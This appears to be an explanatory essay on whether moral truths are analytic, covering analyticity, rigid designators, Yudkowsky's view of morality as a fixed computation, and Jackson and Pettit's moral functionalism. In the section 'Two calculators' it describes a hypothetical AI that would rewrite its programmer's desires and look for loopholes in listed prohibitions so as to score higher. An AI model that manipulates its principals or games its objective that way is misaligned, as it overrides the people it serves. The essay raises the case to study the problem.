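# Whether moral facts can be analytic facts about a standard that an agent's utility function encodes

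## Standards, utility functions and kinds of truth

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, what would make them true and how anyone could know them. It mostly leaves aside which acts are right. One of its problems is what kind of truth, if any, a moral claim has. This is hard to settle even for "cruelty is wrong", which most people accept without hesitation. That claim may be true in the way that "bachelors are unmarried" is true, so that anyone who denies it has misunderstood a word. It may be more like "7 is prime", which no experiment could refute but which hardly seems to be about the meanings of words. Or it may resemble "smoking causes cancer", which researchers had to establish by studying smokers.

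Some writers compare moral statements to the statements about bachelors and the prime number. They hold that "moral" names a particular standard, a rule that scores states of the world, so statements about how it scores them are true by definition. On this view, an agent who pursues something else has made no mistake about morality, just as someone who collects odd numbers has made no mistake about even ones. Whether the view works depends a good deal on what "standard" and "true by definition" mean, and people use both phrases in more than one sense.

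### Scores that judge and scores that describe

A standard is a rule that scores or ranks states of the world or acts. The moral standard, on the view just sketched, is whichever standard the word "moral" names. A utility function also gives each outcome a number, but its usual job is to describe an agent. The numbers are such that the agent's choices come out as maximising expected value, which is the average of the outcomes' scores, each weighted by its probability. (Such a function exists only if the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms.)

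Suppose that a carter has a load to deliver and an exhausted horse. Here are three outcomes, with invented numbers.

| Outcome | Score on a standard that condemns cruelty | The carter's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Horse unhurt, load on time | 10 | 10 |
| Horse unhurt, load late | 8 | 1 |
| Carter whips the horse, load on time | 0 | 9 |

If the carter lets the horse rest, there is a 30 per cent chance that the load will still arrive on time. Resting then has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6 on the standard and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 on his utility function. Whipping the horse gets the load there on time for certain, and has a value of 0 on the standard and 9 on his utility function. Resting is therefore better by the standard, but the carter whips the horse because his utility function ranks whipping higher.

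The two columns are mathematically the same kind of object, but they differ in what would give anyone a reason to change a number. The carter's utilities have to fit his choices, so if he turned out to rest the horse after all, we would need to correct them. Nothing he does could show that the standard's scores are wrong. This is true even of a carter whose utilities are 10, 8 and 0, so that his utility function encodes the standard and he rests his horse. If he takes to drink and starts whipping it, his utility function has changed but the standard has not, which is why we can say that he has become worse.

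Some moral rules do not look like a list of scores for states of the world. "Do not yourself kill" is agent-relative, meaning that it gives different agents different aims. It gives Ann the aim that she herself not kill, even if one killing by her would prevent two by Ben, and it gives Ben the aim that he himself not kill.

The fact that an act meets or fails a standard is not mysterious in itself. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon treats justice as a convention that people adopt for their mutual advantage. On such an account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, moral facts are no more puzzling than facts about what is legal or polite. Those who hold that "moral" names a scoring function can say the same without appealing to a convention, since a function, like a number, does not need anyone to enact it. But there are endlessly many such functions, including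 one that awards points for cruelty, so they must explain how the word "moral" came to name one of them and not another.

### Three distinctions

Calling a sentence "true by definition" suggests three different things: that the meanings of its words make it true, that we can know it without observation, and that it could not have been false. Philosophers long treated these as one. As late as 1956, Grice and Strawson's *In Defense of a Dogma* mentioned "necessary" and "contingent", or "a priori" and "empirical", as other labels philosophers had used for the distinction between analytic and synthetic.

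An analytic truth is a sentence that is true because of what its words mean; the truth of a synthetic sentence depends on something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "pediatricians are doctors" as an analytic example and "pediatricians are rich" as a synthetic one. Immanuel Kant said that in an analytic judgement the subject already contains the predicate. The logician Gottlob Frege replaced this metaphor with a procedure in which we substitute synonyms for synonyms and see whether a logical truth results. "All pediatricians are doctors" becomes "all doctors that specialise in children are doctors", which remains true whatever nouns and verbs we put into it. The philosopher Michael Devitt pointed out that the original sentence's truth depends only partly on meaning. Meaning allows the substitution, but the resulting logical truth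 has to be true as well.

Conceptual truths are similar to analytic truths, and many authors do not separate the two. A conceptual truth holds because of the nature of the concepts in it, and its terms may have no definitions to substitute. "Red things are coloured" seems to be a conceptual truth, yet nobody can say what to add to "coloured" to define "red", except red itself.

A truth is a priori if we can know it without observing the world, and a posteriori if knowing it requires observation. A truth is necessary if it could not have been false, whether or not anyone can know it a priori, and contingent if it could have been false.

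A priori truths need not be obvious. For example, 54,173,879 is not prime, because it is the product of the primes 6,841 and 7,919. Someone who tried the primes in order as divisors would fail more than eight hundred times before finding one that worked. They could do this by reasoning alone, but they could easily make a mistake. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether arithmetical truths like this are also analytic. Kant thought that even 7 + 5 = 12 was synthetic, because the concept of 12 is not contained in the concepts of 7, 5 and addition. Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic and definitions. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in one of Frege's axioms, but the disagreement has continued.

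The example matters for morality because it shows how moral truths could be true by definition even though people disagree about right and wrong, sometimes for centuries. A standard could be so complicated that working out what it implies is as laborious as factoring a large number. A related puzzle is what philosophers call the paradox of analysis. If an analysis only replaces a word with a synonym, it should be as uninformative as "brothers are male siblings", yet the analyses that philosophers care about are informative. Anyone who offers a long definition of "moral" has to explain how competent speakers could use the word without noticing the definition.

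In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam distinguished necessity from a priori knowledge. Their best-known case is "water is H2O". Chemists discovered this, and reflecting on the word "water" would never have revealed it. Yet water could not have been anything else. If we imagine a planet whose lakes hold some other clear, drinkable liquid, we are imagining lakes filled with something other than water.

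Kripke's explanation, in *Naming and Necessity*, relies on what he called rigid designators, which are terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation we use them to describe. "Richard Nixon" is a rigid designator, but "the winner of the 1968 presidential election" is not, because it would have picked out Hubert Humphrey if he had won, while "Richard Nixon" would still have picked out Nixon. If "water" and "H2O" are both rigid and pick out the same stuff in the actual world, then they pick out the same stuff in every possible situation, even if it took a long time to discover that water is H2O.

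A rigid term still has to get its referent somehow, often from a description. Early speakers might have settled what "water" refers to by using the description "the liquid in our lakes and rivers". Such a reference-fixing description settles what the term refers to without giving its meaning. Hence "water fills the lakes" is not a necessary truth, since the lakes might have been dry. Kripke's own example is the metre. Suppose that someone fixes the reference of "one metre" as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. He then knows a priori, without measuring, that the stick is one metre long at that moment. But this truth is contingent, because the stick might have been longer then if somebody had heated it.

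| Sentence | Analytic? | A priori? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelors are unmarried | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 54,173,879 is not prime | Yes for Frege, no for Kant | Yes | Yes |
| Water is H2O | No | No | Yes |
| The Paris stick is one metre long | No | Yes | No |
| Smoking causes cancer | No | No | No |

Showing that "cruelty is wrong" is necessarily true does not show that it is analytic, or that anyone could know it a priori. If "moral" is a rigid designator, people who grew up admiring cruelty might use the same word for a different standard, but cruelty would still be wrong in our sense of "wrong".

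### Whether anything is analytic

All this assumes that "analytic" marks a real class of sentences. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American logician Quine (1951) denied that anyone had shown this. He accepted "no unmarried man is married" as a truth of logic, because it stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". He questioned sentences like "no bachelor is married", which becomes a truth of logic only after we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". Calling such sentences analytic therefore requires an account of what makes two expressions synonymous.

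A dictionary cannot settle what makes two expressions synonymous, because the lexicographer only reports a synonymy that he believes usage already contains. Nor is it enough that we can exchange the expressions in any sentence without changing its truth. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pass that test, if they apply to exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" to the language lets the test tell them apart, because it is false that necessarily all creatures with hearts have kidneys. Quine compared this reasoning to "a closed curve in space", because the strengthened test works only for someone who already understands "necessarily" as "it is analytic that".

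He also offered a rival picture, in which we test our beliefs against experience together and never one at a time. We can therefore keep any sentence if we change enough of the others, and we might one day give up any of them. He noted that some had proposed dropping even the law of excluded middle, according to which every statement is either true or false, to simplify quantum mechanics. On this picture, a belief that seems true by meaning is only one that we would be very slow to abandon.

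Quine allowed one clear case of synonymy. Someone who introduces a new expression purely as an abbreviation makes it synonymous with the expression it abbreviates. A writer can stipulate that "M-good" is short for "scores high on function M", and "whatever is M-good scores high on M" is then as analytic as anything could be. But nobody introduced the word "moral" in this way. To claim that it already means "scores high on M" is to report a synonymy in usage, which is the kind of claim Quine found obscure. He later argued that even a stipulated definition has no lasting special status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if Newton had laid down "force is mass times acceleration" as a definition, our acceptance of it would still depend on how well the surrounding theory fared.

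Grice and Strawson thought that Quine had asked for too much. Philosophers largely agree on which sentences to call analytic, including sentences they weren't taught as examples, which would be strange if the word marked no distinction. Words can also make sense even if we can define them only in terms of each other. Grice and Strawson's example is "morally wrong", "blameworthy" and "breach of moral rules", which few people would call senseless for that reason.

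Grice and Strawson also tried to explain the notion from outside Quine's circle. In their example, one man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We do not believe him, but we would have to if the child explained the theory and answered questions on it. Another man says that his neighbour's three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means this literally and that the child has not grown abnormally fast. Disbelief is the wrong response to him, because we do not understand what he is claiming and no child he could produce would prove him right. Grice and Strawson accepted that we might give up any form of words. They only asked Quine to distinguish giving up a sentence because it has proved false from giving it up because its words have changed their meaning.

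This reply seems good for words like "bachelor" and "toddler", but it helps less with words that people fight over. In an Ontario court case about same-sex marriage, each side obtained an affidavit from a philosopher, one saying that the meaning of "marriage" was tied to heterosexuality and the other that it was not. "Cruelty is wrong" raises a similar difficulty. If a man sincerely says that there is nothing wrong with cruelty, we may well hesitate between thinking him a monster and thinking that he does not know what "wrong" means. We would have less reason to hesitate if the sentence were as plainly analytic as "bachelors are unmarried".

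Most philosophers accept the distinction all the same. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.48 per cent of the 1,703 who answered this question accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic or lean towards it, and 25.78 per cent reject it or lean that way. Of the 1,749 who answered the question about a priori knowledge, 72.84 per cent accept that there is such knowledge or lean towards that view. That is about two hundred more people, some of whom presumably think, with Kant, that we know things a priori which meaning does not explain.

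### The positions

Opinion on morality itself is more divided. In the PhilPapers survey, the most popular answer, naturalist realism, has the support of 31.64 per cent of 1,024 respondents. Defenders of a single fixed standard say that "moral" names one scoring function, and that whoever maximises another is pursuing something other than morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) counts Frank Jackson and Stephen Finlay among the analytic naturalists, who hold that we can define moral terms in descriptive ones, despite G. E. Moore's argument that it always remains an open question whether a thing with some natural property is good. Others claim only that some moral truths are conceptual truths, available to anyone who shares our moral concepts, whether or not a descriptive definition exists. Synthetic naturalists such as Richard Boyd and David Brink believe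 that moral properties are natural properties and that we have to discover which ones, as chemists discovered what water is. Non-naturalists think that moral properties are real but are not among those that figure in natural science. Relativists think that each speaker or group has its own standard, so two people who seem to contradict each other about cruelty may both be right. Non-cognitivists think that "cruelty is wrong" expresses an attitude, or urges others not to be cruel, rather than reporting a fact. Error theorists think that it does purport to report a fact, but that there is no such fact.

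## The view that morality is one fixed standard

A blunt statement of the view appears in the comments on *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (lukeprog, 2011), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In the post, lukeprog argued against searching for the one correct definition of a moral word. Whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it depends on whether "sound" means vibrations in the air or an experience in somebody's brain, and he thought the answers to moral questions likewise depend on what "right" and "ought" mean. Once a speaker has explained what she means by "right", we can investigate whether an act has that property, and he saw little point in arguing further about her definition.

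One commenter held that "morality" names exactly one standard. A standard, on this account, is a utility function over states of the universe. We could write any standard out in formal logic, and every reasoner who started from the axioms of logic would agree about its verdicts. Only one of the countless possible standards is the moral standard. It has the features we normally associate with morality, such as scoring happiness high and murder low. It is also the standard that the commenter would endorse if fully rational, consistent on reflection and free of weakness of will.

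Every agent that is rational, or could be, contains a pointer to some standard. (In programming, a pointer is a stored address that tells the program where to find something.) The pointer leads to the utility function that the agent tries to maximise, or would try to maximise if it were rational. "Utility function" has a looser sense here than in the carter's table, where the numbers had to fit whatever he did, so a carter who whips his horse and is ashamed of it every evening may still have a pointer to the moral standard. The commenter guessed that most pointers within a light year of Earth lead to the moral standard, that a few do not, and that many agents farther away have pointers to something else.

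This view distinguishes being mistaken about morality from being indifferent to it. A judge who thinks the moral standard permits a murder that it forbids is mistaken, since statements about what the standard permits or forbids are, in the commenter's words, "tautologically true". An alien whose pointer leads to a different standard need not be mistaken about anything. It could correctly judge whether the moral standard permits each murder in history and still continue to commit murder.

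The other party to the exchange suspected that this was only personal taste in objective language, and asked whether there was really one such standard in the universe and not one for each agent. The commenter replied that there was "precisely one". Each agent has its own pointer, but the moral standard does not multiply with the agents. (The commenter also counted it as analytic that praise and blame, correctly applied, raise the moral standard's value.)

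The phrase "precisely one" can suggest more than the commenter claimed. Another LessWrong post, *Questions for Moral Realists*, separates three ideas that are often grouped together as moral realism: that moral statements refer to something real, that only one moral standard is the true one, and that this standard is rationally binding. The commenter plainly accepts the first idea, but does not argue that other standards are false or defective, only that they are not what "morality" names. On this view, the moral standard also does not bind every rational agent, because an alien can be perfectly rational in maximising something else.

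The exchange does not explain how "morality" came to name this function rather than one of the many others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, had proposed an answer three years earlier. Several of his examples are about machines because he was interested in how to build one that does what is right.

### A very large computation

*Is Morality Given?*, a dialogue on the same site, presents the difficulty. Subhan describes aliens who land on Earth and start slitting throats, and who would not think murder wrong even if they knew every fact and had heard every argument. His friend Obert is sure they are mistaken, but when Subhan asks which step of their reasoning is wrong, Obert can only guess that they have "a bad axiom".

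Yudkowsky's own account, in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), begins with a child strapped to a railway track and a train coming. If we should save the child and flipping a switch will stop the train, then we should flip the switch. If pulling a string flips the switch, then we should pull the string. "Should" passes backwards from effects to their causes. When we ask why we should do each thing, the answer is the next effect, until we ask why the child should live. Somebody might reply that she could grow up to be a great scientist, but then we can ask why there should be great scientists. If the reply is a general rule that it is better for any child to live than to die, we can ask where the rule came from. If things can get their "should" only from other things that already have it, it is hard to see how anything came to have it.

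Yudkowsky then turns from what is right to what happens in a brain when it labels something "right". He imagines a simple planning machine for saving a child. The machine searches forward from the actions open to it and marks every situation it can reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and marks every situation that leads to one of those. When the two trails of marks meet, the machine has a plan and carries it out. For this machine, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living". The origin of the backward marks is no puzzle, because the backward search starts from the child's survival.

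In a human being "should" stands for a far larger computation. Yudkowsky gives a sample of it: whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they are in control of their own lives. The computation also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them. Nobody can write it down, both because of its size and because the people who use it all day have no access to it, any more than they could list the neurons in their own brains. This gives him an answer to the paradox of analysis. Competent speakers do not notice the definition of "right" because it would fill volumes and they have never seen it. (He answers Moore's open question in much the same way.)

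Yudkowsky argues by analogy with division that things can really have a property that somebody has to compute, provided that the computation is stable. He is answering the objection that a label which brains apply is not a feature of the world. Suppose that people automatically saw every group of objects as having a "remainder-ness", which was in fact the remainder after dividing the number of objects by 5. They would be wrong to think that remainder-ness was an extra physical ingredient, like electric charge, but they would be right that a group of 17 objects has a remainder of 2 and not 3.

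The answer then depends mainly on whether the computation that "right" refers to takes the speaker as an input. Write V(p, s) for the score that a person p's current values give to a situation s. "Right" might be a two-place function like this, which looks up somebody's values and then applies them. Or it might be a one-place function, V₀(s), which depends only on features of the situation, such as whether anyone was killed or whether people are happy.

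To compare the two readings, Yudkowsky imagines a pill that would make him want to kill people. On the two-place reading, killing becomes right for him once he has swallowed it, because the function now evaluates killing by his new values. On the one-place reading, killing is as wrong as it was before. He might still kill people, but then, as he puts it, "something other than morality would be controlling my actions". Most people would describe the case in this second way, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of "right" does not depend on the speaker's current wishes.

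V₀ includes arguments that Yudkowsky has not yet heard, so he regards his current values as an approximation to it and can be wrong about it. This leaves room for moral progress. People who thought they should enslave defeated enemies were wrong, and we are no doubt wrong about something too. When two people argue about what is right, each is estimating what they would come to believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Those two conclusions might be much closer than their current opinions. Yudkowsky thinks there is good reason to hope so, since human brains are built alike, but he does not claim to have proved it.

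### Two calculators

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord summarized this position as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary and wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) to explain why. He imagines that a programmer builds an AI on the principle "Do what I want" and that the AI ends up with the following utilities.

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Utility for the AI |
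|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 of X | +20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 of Y | +60 |

The numbers fit a rule that counts each thing the programmer wants as 1 if he wants it weakly and 2 if he wants it strongly. The outcome would be a catastrophe, even though the rule looks like a fair rendering of "Do what I want". If the programmer weakly wants X, and X is hard to get, the machine scores higher by changing him so that he strongly wants something easy to supply, such as iron atoms, and then supplying as much of it as possible.

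Yudkowsky considers several repairs and thinks none will work. If the designers cap the utilities, or make the AI ignore how strongly the programmer wants things, it will still gain by making him want something it is certain to get. If they forbid the AI to modify him at all, it can't talk to him, since talking to people changes them. If they forbid only listed kinds of interference, it has a motive to find a kind not on the list.

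He is interested in how differently people judge because it bears on moral philosophy. We do not think a future is good just because the people in it want something and that thing exists. If we did, we would happily let someone alter us to crave iron.

He compares two calculators on which somebody presses "2", "+" and "3". The first computes what 2 + 3 is, so it should display 5, and if a fault makes it display 6, it has given a wrong answer. The second computes what it will itself display when somebody presses those keys. Whatever it displays, whether 5, 6 or 40, will be correct, but it isn't doing arithmetic.

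Yudkowsky thinks that when we ask what is right, we resemble the calculator that adds. If the question were "What will I decide to do?", any decision would be right as soon as we made it. He therefore takes "I should X" to mean that X answers a fixed question, which begins with how to save my friends and my people from harm and how we can all have more fun, and continues for about a thousand items. Morality can come from human preferences, in the sense that human brains happen to ask this question, without anything that anyone wants being right. Similarly, an adding machine works out sums because of its wiring, but the wiring does not make 2 + 3 equal 5. The common complaint that basing morality on human preferences makes anything anyone wants right would hold if "right" worked like the calculator that predicts its own display.

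Yudkowsky's view is closer to Ord's summary than his tone suggests. He allows that moral arguments can change our ultimate aims, and even what we count as a moral argument, as long as these changes develop from the same starting point. If Ord's "I" means the speaker as she is now, and being fully informed includes hearing every argument but not taking pills that change her aims, then much the same acts will be right on both formulas, but for different reasons. On Ord's formula, they are right because the informed speaker would attempt them, whereas on Yudkowsky's they are right because they save people from harm and so on, and the fact that an informed speaker would attempt them is at most a sign of this.

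### Dividing a pie

Four years later, Yudkowsky tried again with a narrower word, "fair". In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), three people find a pie at the same moment in a place nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks the fair division takes equal account of everybody's ideas about what is fair.

Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. Nobody baked the pie or found it first, so the usual complications are absent, and fairness here is simply the procedure of dividing into equal parts. With one pie and three people, each gets a third. Zaire may complain that Yudkowsky has won by defining "fair" to suit himself. Yudkowsky replies that he is no more high-handed than mathematicians who lay down that two different numbers never have the same successor. They use this axiom to specify that they are talking about numbers, not to ask anyone to accept an unproved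 claim about them. He uses equal division in the same way to specify that he is talking about fairness.

Xannon's proposal has a worse problem, although it sounds more democratic. If "fair" means "what everyone thinks is fair", we have to know what "fair" means before we can find out what everyone thinks is fair. Yudkowsky compares it to saying that fzeem is what everyone thinks is fzeem. Xannon's definition seems informative only because we already have an idea of fairness that involves equal shares.

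Real disputes about fairness are more complicated, and Yudkowsky describes three ways they can arise. People may share the same idea of fairness but derive the wrong conclusion from it, as they might make an error in multiplication. If there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive, somebody who insists on equal slices, so that all of them starve, may have misapplied a principle of equity that really calls for drawing lots. People may also apply the shared idea to false beliefs about the world, such as that there are two pies, or that Zaire has no experiences and therefore does not matter. In both cases somebody is mistaken, and a proof or evidence could in principle show it. Finally, the parties may attach different functions to the word "fair", in which case they want different things but may not notice because they use the same word.

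This is one of the more useful parts of the theory, because it explains why moral arguments sometimes make progress and sometimes do not. But it is rarely obvious whether proof or evidence could settle a particular disagreement. One reader of the post could imagine a world in which human moral intuitions differed too much to form anything coherent, and worried that he already lived in it. If he is right, much of what passes for moral disagreement can't be settled by proof or evidence, and "we" in Yudkowsky's account covers fewer people than Yudkowsky hopes.

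Philosophers have told Yudkowsky that he is treating "fair" as a rigid designator, a description he does not much like. He observes that someone who hears the word "numbers" and thinks of geometry has attached the sound to something else without saying anything false. He wants to talk about fairness itself, whatever word people use for it. The commenter of 2011, by contrast, made a claim about what the word "morality" names. If another community used "moral" for a standard that rewards cruelty, Yudkowsky would only need to oppose their cruelty, not correct their vocabulary.

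He has a further argument that rightness is a matter of logic. People who doubt that morality comes from God often ask whether it would be good to slaughter babies if God commanded it. If it would not, then God's commands are not what makes things good. Yudkowsky applies the same test to everything physical. Imagine a great stone tablet with the moral law carved on it, and then imagine that somebody recarves it to recommend torture. Torture would not become right. Nor would any other change to the physical world make it so, and he concludes that moral truths must be logical, because the mark of a logical truth is that we cannot coherently picture a world where it is false. (Physical facts still help to determine whether a particular act is right, since the function needs a situation to score.)

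If we share his reaction to the tablet, it shows only that the basic moral truths are necessary. "Water is H2O" is also necessary, but it is neither analytic nor a priori. To show that the basic moral truths are also logical truths, he has to rely on his earlier claim that "right" refers to a computation.

### An agent that maximises paperclips

In these essays, the role of Subhan's aliens is played by Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible. Clippy is a simpler example than a murderer because it feels no hatred and has no rival moral code. It would turn a hospital or a scrapyard into paperclips for the same reason, which is to have more paperclips.

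Yudkowsky denies that Clippy has a mistaken opinion about what is right, and he explains why with an analogy to mathematical elegance. Some short, surprising proofs give him a feeling of elegance. If somebody rewired his brain so that he got the feeling from proofs whose wording contained many vowels, those proofs would not become elegant, and the feeling would now be about vowels. Likewise, if somebody reprogrammed a person to count paperclips, she would not have acquired a new theory of what is right. She would be pursuing what leads to paperclips, and he thinks this would even feel different to her. Some of his readers doubted that it would, since anyone who could rewire a brain could presumably leave the old feeling in place. But the argument doesn't need the claim about feelings, because it depends only on which function the agent computes.

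So Clippy computes what Yudkowsky calls "clippyflurph" and does not weigh justifications at all, even badly. Obert could not find a faulty step in the aliens' reasoning, and on this account there need not be one, since they may have reasoned perfectly about what would best serve their ends. Their throat-slitting is still wrong, because "wrong" refers to how the moral function scores the act, regardless of how well they reasoned.

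Yudkowsky says that it is *really* better to do what is right than to make paperclips. "Better" has a truth condition, and spelling it out gives an ordering that puts life and happiness above paperclips. Clippy's choice of paperclips is arbitrary on this view, because an arbitrary choice is one without a justification, and there is no justification for maximising paperclips. Clippy finds that saving lives produces no clippyflurph, but Yudkowsky says this is unrelated to the charge of arbitrariness and doesn't make saving lives arbitrary. If someone asks for a verdict that doesn't depend on any standard, he replies that "really" must mean something too, and that its meaning will turn out to be another ordering.

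Yudkowsky admits that none of this would change what Clippy does. Logical facts have no effect on the world unless something in it computes them, and Clippy, like a pocket calculator, does not compute what is better. He thinks there are too many possible kinds of mind for any argument to persuade them all. People who hoped that morality would be binding on every rational being will feel cheated, and he tells them outright that he cannot give them that.

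### Three theses

*By Which It May Be Judged* soon drew a reply from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on the forum. In *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), he pointed out that logicians have a method for checking proofs. Once they have checked a proof in a consistent system, they know that nobody will later prove the opposite. By contrast, people often overturn moral arguments, and someone who heard the same arguments in another order, or in another mood, might reach different conclusions. He wrote that, for all we know, a person reasoning about fairness is "just taking a random walk".

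RobbBB, another contributor, answered by dividing Yudkowsky's view into three theses.

- **Semantic:** logically precise versions of fairness, harm, obligation and the like are reasonable candidates for what moral words mean. They may not be what everyone has in mind, but they improve on everyday usage as a definition by genome would improve on our everyday idea of a dog.
- **Metaphysical:** these precise versions commit us to nothing stranger than physics, logic and mathematics. They need sets, functions and causes, but no divine commands and no irreducible "oughtness".
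- **Normative:** it is useful to go on speaking in moral terms, provided that we give them precise meanings of this kind. Doing so helps us to persuade others and to motivate ourselves, and the reasons against it are too weak to outweigh this.

Yudkowsky liked the division. He claimed that a precise description of morality exists, though he did not claim to have given one. He said that his own moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes his listeners share, not to axioms.

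The pill, the calculators and the pie support the semantic thesis. They show that a fixed function fits our use of "right" and "fair" better than "whatever I want" or "whatever everyone thinks" does. The planning machine and the remainders support the metaphysical thesis, and so does an example with apples. If we grind up a table that holds a heap of two apples and a heap of three, we will not find a 6 in the powder, even though the product of the two heaps is 6. The stone tablet also supports this thesis, because it suggests that no physical object could be the source of morality, even if its inscription said it was.

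Yudkowsky offers less support for the normative thesis. He argues that people who conclude that nothing matters because events carry no tags stating their value have confused a missing tag with a tag that reads zero. Clippy's indifference is also no reason for us to become indifferent. These points count against giving up morality, but they do not show that moral language is useful, which is what the thesis claims.

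Wei Dai said he could not think of an objection to the other two theses if he granted the semantic one, but he doubted that anyone knew how to carry it out for morality. He noted that arriving at a precise definition takes a different kind of thinking from the kind we can use once we have one. RobbBB compared present-day ethics to arithmetic among the Pythagoreans, who split into warring camps over irrational numbers. Their confusion did not stop later mathematicians from making the subject exact. Wei Dai accepted only that morality might turn out the same way. He expected a correct theory of rational choice to be fairly simple, which would help people recognise it, whereas human values may be so complicated that we will have no similar guide.

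Even if all three theses are true, they do not imply that there is only one moral standard. The semantic thesis refers to "reasonable" candidates, and there may be several. RobbBB listed some possible meanings of "morality", among them the procedure that produces the best balance of good experiences over bad and the procedure that best satisfies agents' preferences. These conflict in the case of a widow who would rather know that her husband betrayed her than stay happily deceived. Yet each is a fixed function that does not depend on the speaker's wishes and requires no strange objects. As another commenter observed, the philosophers Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and Frank Jackson also hold views that fit the three theses, and lukeprog could accept the theses without giving up his many definitions. Yudkowsky's case for a single standard therefore rests on his belief that one enormous computation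 already lies behind our use of "right" and is much the same in nearly all of us, which is a claim about human brains that could turn out to be false.

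## The view that moral truths follow from shared moral concepts

Yudkowsky looked for the definition of "right" in the human brain, while Frank Jackson looked for it in the opinions about right and wrong that ordinary speakers share and teach to their children. Jackson and Philip Pettit developed moral functionalism, the view that a moral word gets its meaning from its role in these opinions, much as "bishop" in chess gets its meaning from the rules for moving the piece. They modelled it on a theory about mental words in which "pain" means, roughly, the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince and pull away.

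### Filling the place of "right"

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, call the shared opinions folk morality and sort them into three kinds of clause. Input clauses lead from a description without moral words to a moral verdict, as in "inflicting suffering is bad". Internal role clauses connect moral verdicts with each other, as in "the best of an agent's options is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who come to believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

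Suppose that folk morality had only one clause of each kind:

1. Whipping an exhausted horse is wrong.
2. An act is right exactly when it is not wrong.
3. People who believe that an act is wrong tend to avoid it.

We first replace the moral words with variables, x for rightness and y for wrongness. The clauses become "whipping an exhausted horse has y", "an act has x exactly when it does not have y" and "people who believe that an act has y tend to avoid it". We then claim that there are two properties, x and y, that fit all three clauses. Philosophers call such a claim a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. We can now define an act as right if and only if there are properties x and y that fit the three clauses, and the act has x.

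The real folk morality would be a very long conjunction with many moral words, but the procedure is the same. If T is the whole conjunction, with variables x₁ to xₙ in place of the moral words, and xᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness", then

a is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [a has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)].

The definition has no moral words to the right of "if and only if", so it avoids the circle in Xannon's definition of "fair". It also explains supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If we can define "right" in nonmoral terms, then two acts that are alike in every nonmoral respect must either both be right or both not be right.

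In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson said that we know a priori that an act is right if it has whatever property plays the rightness role, but that we know only a posteriori which property that is.

Jackson and Pettit's main argument draws on how philosophers debate utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics object that it would sometimes require punishing an innocent person, which conflicts with an input clause. They also object that it requires people to do what is best however much they must sacrifice, which concerns an internal role clause, and that nobody could live up to it, which concerns an output clause. Jackson and Pettit think the debate would be over if utilitarians could answer every objection of this sort. We should expect this if the clauses give "right" its meaning, since whatever fitted them all would be rightness.

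If our considered opinions are simply the best evidence we have, we should also expect a moral theory that fits them all to win the debate. A theory of the planets that fitted every observation would win the debate among astronomers, but the observations are not part of the meaning of "planet". Jackson and Pettit discuss a similar worry, that "impermissible" keeps the same meaning while people argue about whether killing is always impermissible except in self-defence. They ask what fixes the meaning if clauses like this one do not. Intending to use the word as other people do is not enough, because intentions can fail and the other people's meaning has to come from somewhere.

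This is a fair challenge, but the moral functionalists' own example of the word "poisonous" counts against them. They say that people can disagree about which substances are poisonous as long as they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. Perhaps many input clauses are like entries in a list of poisons, which we draw up by using the word and which are not part of its meaning. Moral functionalists then have to say which clauses define "right" and which are only widely held opinions about what is right.

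### When folk morality grows up

People's moral opinions conflict. Many would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the same five, and they struggle to find a principle that permits the one act and forbids the other. If some of these opinions contradict each other, no properties can fit them all, and a definition based on them would imply that nothing is right. Jackson therefore defines moral words by their place in *mature* folk morality, which is what folk morality would become after debate and reflection had removed its inconsistencies and any attitudes we saw we had to drop.

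The opposite danger is that too many properties fit. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objected that Jackson's definitions assume that only one sequence of properties (a list with one property for each moral word) satisfies folk morality. If folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that some sequence satisfies it, it may be weak enough for several to do so.

This can happen with the three-clause morality. Wrongness might be the property of causing needless suffering or of damaging somebody's goods. Whipping an exhausted horse does both, if an injured horse is worth less, and people tend to avoid acts of both kinds. But some other acts have only one of these properties, so whether they are wrong depends on which property wrongness is.

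| Act | If wrongness is causing needless suffering | If wrongness is damaging somebody's goods |
|---|---|---|
| Whipping an exhausted horse | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mocking a lonely man | Wrong | Right |
| Burning a neighbour's old chair, which he never misses | Right | Wrong |

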